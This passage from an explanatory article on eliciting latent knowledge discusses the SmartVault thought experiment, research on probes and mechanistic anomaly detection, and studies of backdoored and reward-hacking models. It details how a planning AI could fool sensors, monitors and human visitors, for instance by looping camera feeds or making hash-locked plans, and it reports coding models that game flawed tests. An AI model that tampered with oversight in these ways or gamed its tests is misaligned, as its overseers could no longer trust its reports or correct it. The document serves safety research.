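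Kumar's version trains one part of the model to propose experiments and another to estimate how likely a person is to be confidently wrong about the result. A high estimate would suggest that the vault is tricking its owner. Mark Xu, a co-author of the ELK report, replied that a capable AI can surprise people about anything. For example, it might know that 1,000 chemicals combine into self-replicating proteins when people would expect nothing to happen. A plan that involves no trickery would then get a high estimate too. Restricting the AI to experiments that people understand would exclude such surprises, but it might also exclude the only experiments that could detect a sophisticated fake. Kumar himself noted that collecting the training data is dangerous, because the vault has to carry out its plans first. In the original scheme, people can judge a plan from its forecast before it is carried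 out.

In one of Christiano's two counterexamples, no experiment reveals the problem. The plan involved tampering with the instruments that record the results, so that no further action can repair them, or with whatever carries out the experiment. The owner could insist on using the AI's own sensors and motors, since ruining those would cripple the AI too. But the AI may have built other tools in the meantime, or altered the video so that it looks harmless but still carries useful information. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that if the owner sends a person to visit the vault, the AI might incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. In all these cases the owner lacks the evidence, but the predictor may know exactly what happened.

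In the other counterexample, the experiment itself does the tampering. An AI asked for signs of tampering could create some, and if it can do so in any room, the signs don't show whether the room had already been tampered with. One possible remedy is to count steps. Revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so a room would be suspicious if a short sequence of actions made something look wrong.

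Christiano shows how this could fail by supposing that an AI spends $10N + 100$ steps tampering, and that undoing the work takes $N$ steps. If it tampers for $T$ steps, undoing them takes

$$N = \frac{T - 100}{10}$$

The simplest attempt in his example takes 200 steps, so that is what tampering from scratch costs.

| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it | Compared with 200 steps from scratch |
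|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Much shorter |
| 1,100 | 100 | Half as long |
| 2,100 | 200 | Equal |
| 3,100 | 300 | Longer |

The Alignment Research Center's post mistakenly gives 1,100 steps of tampering as a case where undoing takes longer than tampering from scratch. Undoing would take only 100 steps there, while tampering from scratch takes 200. Undoing takes longer only past 2,100 steps of tampering, but the argument still works with that number. After 3,100 steps, the quickest way to make something look wrong is to tamper from scratch, which takes 200 steps, the same as in an untouched room. If the earlier tampering also blocks fresh attempts, the quickest way takes 300 steps, and the room looks safer than an untouched one. A planner that has to pass this test would therefore benefit from tampering more thoroughly. The owner could limit plans to 2,100 steps, but an honest defense might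 need more.

### Comparing covert tampering with visible tampering

A plan that loops the feed has to specify which recording the monitor should play. A slight change to that part of the plan might make the monitor show last week's cleaners walking through a locked vault. A person who understands neither plan can see that the altered one leads to an impossible video, and can reject the original because the two are so similar. Another version of the idea is to stop a plan halfway, when it may already have caused something suspicious but has not yet disabled the means of detecting it.

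The comparison requires only accurate forecasts for the altered plans, so it could work even if nobody can find the tampering in the predictor's activations. It would not show which of two looped plans loses the diamond, but the owner would reject both.

Christiano's counterexample is a plan so brittle that any small change prevents the tampering altogether. The plan uses a hash, a short value computed from data, which changes unpredictably if any of the data change. The AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash. Someone then alters action 34,279, a change that should have made the tampering visible. The hash no longer matches, so the device cuts the power and the camera keeps filming the room.

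A less contrived version involves a chaotic environment, where changing the action at step 17 affects what is possible at step 140. A visible version of the plan would need different preparations from the start. The two plans might be similar in an abstract sense that an AI could recognize, even though their lists of motor commands look nothing alike. The method fails because people cannot recognize the similarity, even if the predictor is missing no information. If people reject all the tampering they do recognize, the brittle kind remains.

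The comparison can also be too sensitive. Davidad suggested that if an AI can tamper covertly from a given state, some other sequence of actions of similar length should lead from that state to bizarre readings that no untampered room would produce. Christiano agreed, but was not sure that anyone could use this to flag tampering, because every state might lead to bizarre readings. An honest plan that updates the camera's software is also a small change away from a plan that makes the camera show nonsense.

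### Hardening the sensors

Seals, encryption and stronger locks instead change which plan the planner prefers. Suppose a looped feed has a 0.99 chance of showing a diamond and an honest defense has a 0.95 chance. If a seal lowers the looped feed's chance to 0.90, the planner will choose the honest defense, whatever the predictor represents. A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggested giving the camera a secret scratch or watermark, which a thief could not copy from the diamond alone. This might expose a thief who builds a fake picture, but a recording of the camera's own feed would include the mark.

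Christiano gives no specific counterexample to hardening. The Alignment Research Center says only that it is generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. Christiano's exchange with Davidad suggests one reason. Davidad had pointed out that the diamond starts out safe, so the vault has little to gain from complicated tampering. Christiano replied that honest defense gets harder as attackers get more sophisticated, while tampering may stay about as difficult as before. If a better thief lowers the honest plan's chances to 0.85, the looped feed again scores higher, at 0.90. Christiano and colleagues also consider it dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

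Hardening can also add failed tampering attempts to the training records, which makes detecting tampering more useful for prediction. Christiano starts from hardening to argue that an AI could not complete sufficiently difficult tampering without trying to.

### What a new prediction target changes

Write $s$ for the reading of a new sensor that the predictor must forecast along with the camera. The predictor can now merge two inputs without cost only if

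$$P(o_{>t}, s \mid x) = P(o_{>t}, s \mid x')$$

for every possible combination of readings. The two looped plans call for the same footage, but a scale that the thief cannot fake shows the diamond's weight under one and nothing under the other. The theft is no longer loss-irrelevant. The developers can also decide how much it matters. Making the scale a target in 1 episode in 10, instead of 1 in 1,000, raises the cost of merging the plans from 0.001 bits per episode to 0.1.

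This does not help with a fact that the inputs do not reveal. Suppose the thief backs out on 40% of looped nights, and nothing beforehand shows which nights those will be. The best forecast is a 60% chance of an empty pedestal each looped night, with an average loss of about 0.97 bits that training cannot reduce. The predictor learns how often the thief succeeds, but not what he will do tonight. Reading the scale at six would settle the question, because the scale would then supply evidence. If even the new sensor cannot reveal the fact, as when the original screen surrounds the scale too, forecasting the sensor's readings gives the predictor no reason to distinguish the two cases.

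A new target is also useless if no efficient procedure can distinguish an honest plan from a tampering one. Accurately forecasting a sensor that responds to the difference would distinguish them, so the predictor will forecast that sensor badly. If such a procedure exists but training has not yet found it, adding the target pushes the predictor toward learning it.

The benefit disappears once the planner's score includes the new sensor. Consider three plans, with the probability that each sensor gives a normal reading:

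| Plan | Camera | Scale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loop the feed and let the thief in | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loop the feed, let him in and put a lead weight on the scale | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A planner that scores both readings chooses the plan with the lead weight. Under that plan the scale no longer responds to the diamond, so the predictor can again merge a version of the plan that unlocks the glass case with one that keeps it locked. The theft is therefore loss-irrelevant, and the owner needs another sensor. If the developers retrain the predictor on the plans the planner chose, the records will contain few episodes in which the scale's reading depends on the diamond.

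Of these proposals, Wentworth's gives the best warning before a plan runs, because it creates an incentive for the predictor to represent the theft but none for the planner to hide it. It should be used only rarely. The verdicts below concern a particular fact, such as the theft. "Inputs" means the plan and the sensor readings from before it starts.

| Proposal | Inputs carry no evidence | Prediction does not need the fact | No efficient procedure can extract it | Predictor represents it, reporter does not report it |
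|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sensors for people who label | Teaches the reporter only how often it happens | Leaves the reporter to infer it alone | Fails | Helps until a plan fools every sensor |
| Sensors hidden from the planner | Gives only a probability | Works if a hidden sensor responds to the fact | Fails, since the forecast would be such a procedure | Works without a reporter, until people select plans by it |
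| Hypothetical sensors | Gives only a probability | Works for sensors like those in training | Fails, since the forecast would be such a procedure | Unreliable for sensors the model knows are absent |
| Experiments afterwards | Work if an untampered experiment is still possible | Work if an untampered experiment is still possible | Work if people can choose the experiment themselves | Work if the AI does not stage the result |
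| Comparison with visible tampering | Fails | Catches the looping, but not the theft | Fails, since the comparison would be such a procedure | Catches tampering unless the plan is brittle |
| Hardened sensors | Prevent some planned tampering, reveal nothing | Prevent some planned tampering, reveal nothing | Prevent some planned tampering, reveal nothing | Prevent some planned tampering, reveal nothing |

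## Proposals that examine the predictor's internal computation

Adding a sensor changes which facts are useful for the predictor's forecasts. Other proposals keep the same sensors and examine the predictor's internal computation for information that its forecasts don't reveal. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only training methods that judge a model by its behavior. They suggest that future work use feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

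The proposals differ in what they look for. A probe looks for the fact itself in the predictor's activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for a change in how the predictor arrives at a good-looking forecast. John Wentworth suggests extracting the predictor's knowledge of how the world works and using it to compute things the predictor never computed.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple function of the predictor's activations, such as a weighted sum, that developers fit to labeled episodes until its output shows whether the diamond is in the vault.

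A probe is the simplest kind of reporter, and its training is ambiguous in the same way as that of other reporters. It is too small to simulate a person's reasoning, but the predictor already computes what the camera will show. The probe can therefore fit the labels from easy episodes by reading that prediction instead of any representation of what actually happened.

In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four text datasets, including the vault written in Python, to test whether probes and similar techniques could avoid this.

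| Dataset | Fact to detect | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there after the program runs | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 25,000 |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really earns a target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and transaction records | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that an editor adds to the text if it does | 5,313 |
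| Function correctness | Whether a short program is right | The results of its test cases | 113,560 |

As with the vault, the measurements are sure to be right only in the trusted part of each dataset. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of tampering without using true labels for any untrusted example. As baselines, they fine-tuned the model on the trusted examples alone or on the measurements from both parts. They compared these with several less obvious techniques:

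- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that someone tampered with some measurements and missed others.
- Dirtiness probing separates trusted from untrusted examples when all the measurements are positive, in the hope that tampered examples look less like trusted ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that shows whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted examples.
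- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples in which they are. The model may then link this prediction to the diamond and not to signs of tampering.

Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random genuine success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All three beat the baselines but did worse than a probe trained on true labels. Probing for evidence of tampering was also the best technique on the stories and the text properties, but it trailed the probe trained on true labels by much more. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

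The scores on the diamond dataset don't show whether the model still tracks the diamond after tampering, because a probe that detects only tampering can get a perfect score. Roger and colleagues removed from the test set the programs in which the diamond stayed in the vault but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. They reasoned that detecting tampering is as useful as detecting the diamond for removing the incentive to tamper. The looped plan that keeps the diamond falls into this excluded category.

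The datasets are also biased toward facts that a model is likely to represent. Roger and colleagues chose tasks where a model could learn the fact from true labels, and where they hoped that predicting the measurements would require computing the fact. They had no simple test to confirm that it did.

They doubted that it held for function correctness. A function that should add two numbers, but returns twice the first, passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A model can predict those passes by following the lines that each test runs, without evaluating the function as a whole. The function's correctness may therefore be loss-irrelevant, which could explain why every technique did badly. But the model also predicted the test results poorly, so the techniques might have failed for a more ordinary reason.

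Nobody in these experiments searched for programs that would fool the detectors, but a planner would do so if its plans had to pass a probe.

### Models that keep a secret

More recent work often starts with a model known to be hiding something. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of such models: one has a secret word such as "gold", one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one knows the user's gender. All were trained to conceal this information when asked directly.

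*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a more flexible kind of probe, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. On the three secret-keeping tasks, this probe outperformed every earlier method that uses the model's internals, and on two of them it also matched or beat the best methods that rely only on questioning the model.

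*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no labeled questions. One language model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores well if it allows a close reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved. For the vault, this method would avoid training on labels that a human simulator also fits. But if the activation contains nothing about the diamond, mentioning the diamond can't help reconstruct the activation.

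*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned readers of this kind that develop blind spots for particular concepts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, question whether the descriptions these readers produce provide any special knowledge of a model's internal workings.

The tests are useful because the right answer is known. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), for example, uses twenty copies of a model, each trained to give hints about one word without naming it. A model can't give good hints about "gold" without using the word internally, so the design guarantees that the model has the knowledge being tested for. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit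 requirement, because if a test model has lost the knowledge it is supposed to withhold, a failure to elicit it shows nothing about the method.

That is the right requirement for comparing ways to extract a secret. Because of it, though, even a perfect score would not show how often an ordinary predictor holds the fact its owner wants to know.

### When nothing rewards holding the fact

An experiment with a simulated robot finger comes much closer to the vault's problem. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the finger push objects that looked identical but differed in mass, stiffness and drag (how quickly they slow down). They trained versions of a predictor, varying which sensor readings each one received and which it had to forecast. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the predictor's activations could recover each property.

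Stiffness barely affects how an object moves, but it clearly affects the force on the finger. The results for stiffness were as follows, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| What the predictor received and forecast | Recovery of stiffness |
|---|---|
| Received touch readings, did not forecast them | −0.01 |
| Forecast touch readings, did not receive them | 0.43 |
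| Received and forecast touch readings | 0.50 |
| Separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the same inputs | 0.78 |

The predictor in the first row had enough information to estimate stiffness, but the probe could not recover it. Representing stiffness would barely have lowered this predictor's loss, much as representing the theft would barely lower the loss of a predictor that receives the whole plan but predicts only the camera footage. The probe could recover stiffness when touch was a prediction target, but not when Tan and colleagues left the moments of contact out of that target. They found the same dependence on prediction targets in recordings from real robots.

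This is good evidence that a trained predictor can fail to represent a fact that its inputs reveal, but a weighted sum can miss information that a more complicated probe would find. These predictors also forecast their own summaries of future images rather than the images themselves, so they could leave out more detail than the vault's predictor could.

Tan and colleagues also found that the facts a probe can read may differ from the facts a predictor uses. When objects were sliding freely, a probe recovered drag from one predictor much less accurately than a separate network recovered it from the inputs. Yet as drag increased, the slides that the predictor forecast shortened at 1.04 times the true rate. A probe read drag almost perfectly from another predictor, which they had trained with extra targets to make drag easy to read, but that predictor wrongly forecast that objects with more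 drag would slide further. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a predictor ignores a fact, and a successful probe doesn't show that the predictor uses the fact correctly.

Language models trained on a flawed reward give a less controlled example. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models to pass incomplete tests that had three known loopholes, and used a complete set of tests only to check the results. Their main model's pass rate rose to 0.86 on the flawed tests, while on the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

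They illustrate the change with a task that asks the model to sort a list. After 40 training steps, the model submits an object that compares as equal to anything, and in its written reasoning it treats this as a correct solution. By step 140, it submits the same trick but states that the trick doesn't sort the list. If the reasoning reflects what the model believed, an honest reporter at step 40 would have called the solution correct, and a better probe would not have helped because the model had not yet learned that the solution was wrong.

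Beigi and colleagues tested for knowledge of true correctness rather than building it in, but they trained their activation probes on scores given to the model's own written assessments. The probes show that an assessment the model can state also appears in its activations. They don't show that probes can find a fact the model never states.

### A diamond swapped between two frames

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't look for the diamond at all. The Alignment Research Center explains it with a thief who removes the diamond and puts a fake in its place between two frames of video, so that the picture never changes. The method would work like this:

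1. The developers collect episodes in which the diamond stays on camera and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own computation, for why it forecasts a steady picture in these episodes. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation is that the diamond's atoms stay where they are, so light reflects off them in the same way from one frame to the next.
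3. The planner proposes the plan in which the thief swaps the diamond. The predictor again forecasts a steady picture.
4. The developers check whether the old explanation accounts for the new forecast. It doesn't, because the atoms in the second frame are different ones. The two frames match because the thief studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way.
5. They reject the plan.

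An atom-for-atom copy would also fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them. In this case, a huge disturbance removed all of them, and the arrangement survived only because somebody carefully restored it.

The check can detect the theft even if the predictor has no belief about the stolen diamond, because the check needs only a difference in the mechanism that produces the prediction. Suppose the predictor stops tracking the diamond as soon as the thief has made the swap. It still has to produce a picture of a diamond for the second frame, and it does so by a different mechanism.

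For the same reason, the check can't distinguish the two looped plans. Both are abnormal, so the owner would reject both without learning which one loses the diamond.

The method also requires the predictor to treat honest and dishonest plans differently. If the predictor combines guards and looped feeds into one quantity, its forecasts for the two have the same explanation. The method cannot detect a screen that was in place before the first reading, because the predictor's computation is the same with or without the screen.

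### How much of the normal explanation to trust

A real predictor may have many reasons to forecast a steady picture, and the developers may not know which ones are good. The Alignment Research Center proposes assuming the worst. Let $p_k$ be the probability that reason $k$ produces the steady picture in the training episodes, and let $e_k(x)$ be the share of the forecast for a new plan $x$ that is due to reason $k$. If the developers believe that bad reasons make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, they can score the plan by

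$$\min_S \sum_{k \in S} e_k(x) \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

Here $S$ is any set of reasons that could be the complete set of good ones. A plan gets a low score if even one of these sets fails to explain its forecast.

Suppose that in 95% of the steady episodes nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 4.9% guards stopped a thief, and in 0.1% a thief looped the feed without anyone noticing. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, $S$ can leave out the loop but not the guards. A plan scores 0 if it relies on a loop and 1 if it relies on guards.

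If guards had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of the episodes, $S$ could leave them out too, and both plans would score 0. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.3% would fix this, but no value of $\varepsilon$ helps with a defense that never appeared in training. The Alignment Research Center considers this a severe problem, because the method may score a clever new defense no better than tampering. A milder version arises when a steady picture has thousands of small causes, since $S$ can leave out any one of them.

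A second sensor might help the method tell new defenses from tampering. When guards keep the diamond on its pedestal, the diamond affects both the camera and a pressure plate beneath it. A thief who fakes the camera picture has to fake the plate's reading as well, so the two readings agree for a different reason. The developers could accept an unfamiliar plan if it still affects both sensors through the diamond's presence. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The method also depends on finding such explanations, and on the center's conjecture that an efficient procedure can tell different mechanisms apart.

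### Detectors tested on planted anomalies

Experimenters can test simpler detectors without a full theory of explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned what normal activations look like on easy questions with names from the first group. They were then tested on whether they could detect uses of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

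The results varied widely by task. On multiplication, the average score across detectors was 0.92 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, on the same scale as before. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the averages were 0.53 and 0.49, about the same as guessing, although the models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names.

An earlier version of the task used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and adding more names usually made detection harder. Some of the earlier success probably came from recognizing an unfamiliar name rather than an unusual way of reaching an answer. A detector in the vault could make the same mistake by flagging any plan with an unfamiliar command.

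Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a trained network's weights and record how the loss on each input changes, instead of comparing activations. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with the losses on any trusted examples.

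The tests of this method mainly used networks with backdoors. On a standard image benchmark with seven attacks and four datasets, the method had an average defense rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 at separating backdoored inputs from normal ones, even when the attackers disguised the activations.

Keenan and colleagues explain the success by noting that a stealthy backdoor must not disturb the network's normal behavior, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary inputs. A predictor's knowledge of looped feeds need not be separate in this way. The predictor may use the same knowledge of cables and cameras on ordinary nights, in which case the losses could move together despite the tampering.

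In both studies the experimenters planted a second mechanism. Johnston and colleagues also excluded combinations of model and task in which the model had not learned the faulty rule, because there was no anomaly to find. This exclusion is reasonable for testing a detector, but it leaves out the predictor that treats guards and loops alike. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) has a similar design. It trains its monitor on one model fine-tuned on harmless data and another fine-tuned entirely on examples of reward hacking, then tests it on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

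The Alignment Research Center proposed a test closer to the original problem. In a small grid world, a robot can push rocks and a diamond in front of two cameras and onto a pressure plate before a thief wakes up. The Center expected that the model would probably need extra prediction targets, such as the true state of the grid, to learn how this world works. Those targets would give the model a reason to represent the diamond's position, so even this test would not cover a predictor that has no such reason.

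### Computing what the predictor never computed

In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth suggests an approach for a predictor that has stopped tracking the diamond. The predictor may still know that thieves take things from open cases and that a locked case stops this thief. Someone could extract that general knowledge, apply it to the plan, and calculate what happens to the diamond while the camera feed is looped.

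Extracting a model from the predictor requires more than a probe, which needs only one readable number. It requires the rules the predictor uses to get from one moment to the next, which are in its weights and may be spread across many layers. It also requires the state of the room at midnight as a starting point, and a way to identify the diamond among the predictor's variables. Identifying the diamond raises the ontology mismatch again, because an extracted model that tracks atoms or unfamiliar patterns still has to be translated into human concepts.

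Running the extracted model requires computation that the predictor had avoided. Suppose simulating the room takes one unit of computation per hour and replaying a recording takes 0.01. A forecast from nine in the evening until six in the morning, with a loop starting at midnight, takes the predictor 3.06 units. Simulating the room for the remaining six hours adds 6 units, which roughly triples the total. That would be practical for one chosen plan but not for every plan in a large search, and it exceeds the small overhead that the ELK report allows. Finding the rules could take far more computation.

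The predictor may also not have learned the rules in a reusable form. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits made accurate predictions without learning a law of force that it could apply elsewhere. Similarly, a predictor that forecasts pictures with many special-purpose shortcuts might have no rules to run forward once the pictures stop depending on the room.

One of Tan and colleagues' experiments resembles a small part of this proposal. They froze a predictor and trained new output parts to estimate how much a push would change an object's movement. They measured error on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error of a model that predicts no effect. The error was 0.34 for an output part trained on the predictor's usual kind of target and 0.19 for one trained directly on the size of the effect. The frozen predictor evidently held information that the usual kind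 of training didn't fully use.

But the better output part learned from the simulator's record of what happened. The vault's owner has no such record for thefts behind a looped feed, and training on ordinary nights doesn't distinguish the diamond being there from the camera showing it. Extraction avoids this ambiguity only if someone can find the rules without labels from easy episodes, and Wentworth offers no procedure for that.

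### What each approach can recover

The verdicts below concern a particular fact, such as whether a theft has taken place.

| Approach | Inputs carry no evidence | Prediction does not need the fact | No efficient procedure can extract it | Predictor represents it, reporter does not report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Gives a probability at best | Fails unless the predictor happens to keep the fact | Fails | Works if training picks out the fact and not what the camera shows |
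| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Fails, though it may flag the tampering that hides the fact | May catch the looping, but not the theft | Fails, since the check would be such a procedure | Catches tampering that changes the mechanism, and may reject new defenses |
| World-model extraction | Gives only a probability | Could work if the predictor has reusable rules and someone can find them | Fails, or takes too long to run | Could work, at a much higher cost than a probe |

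Of the three proposals, only extraction could reveal which looped plan loses the diamond if the predictor has stopped tracking it, but extraction is also the least developed. Tan and colleagues' results suggest an easier option where a trustworthy sensor is available, which is to train the predictor to forecast something that depends on the fact, such as the reading of the scale under the pedestal, and then probe for the fact.
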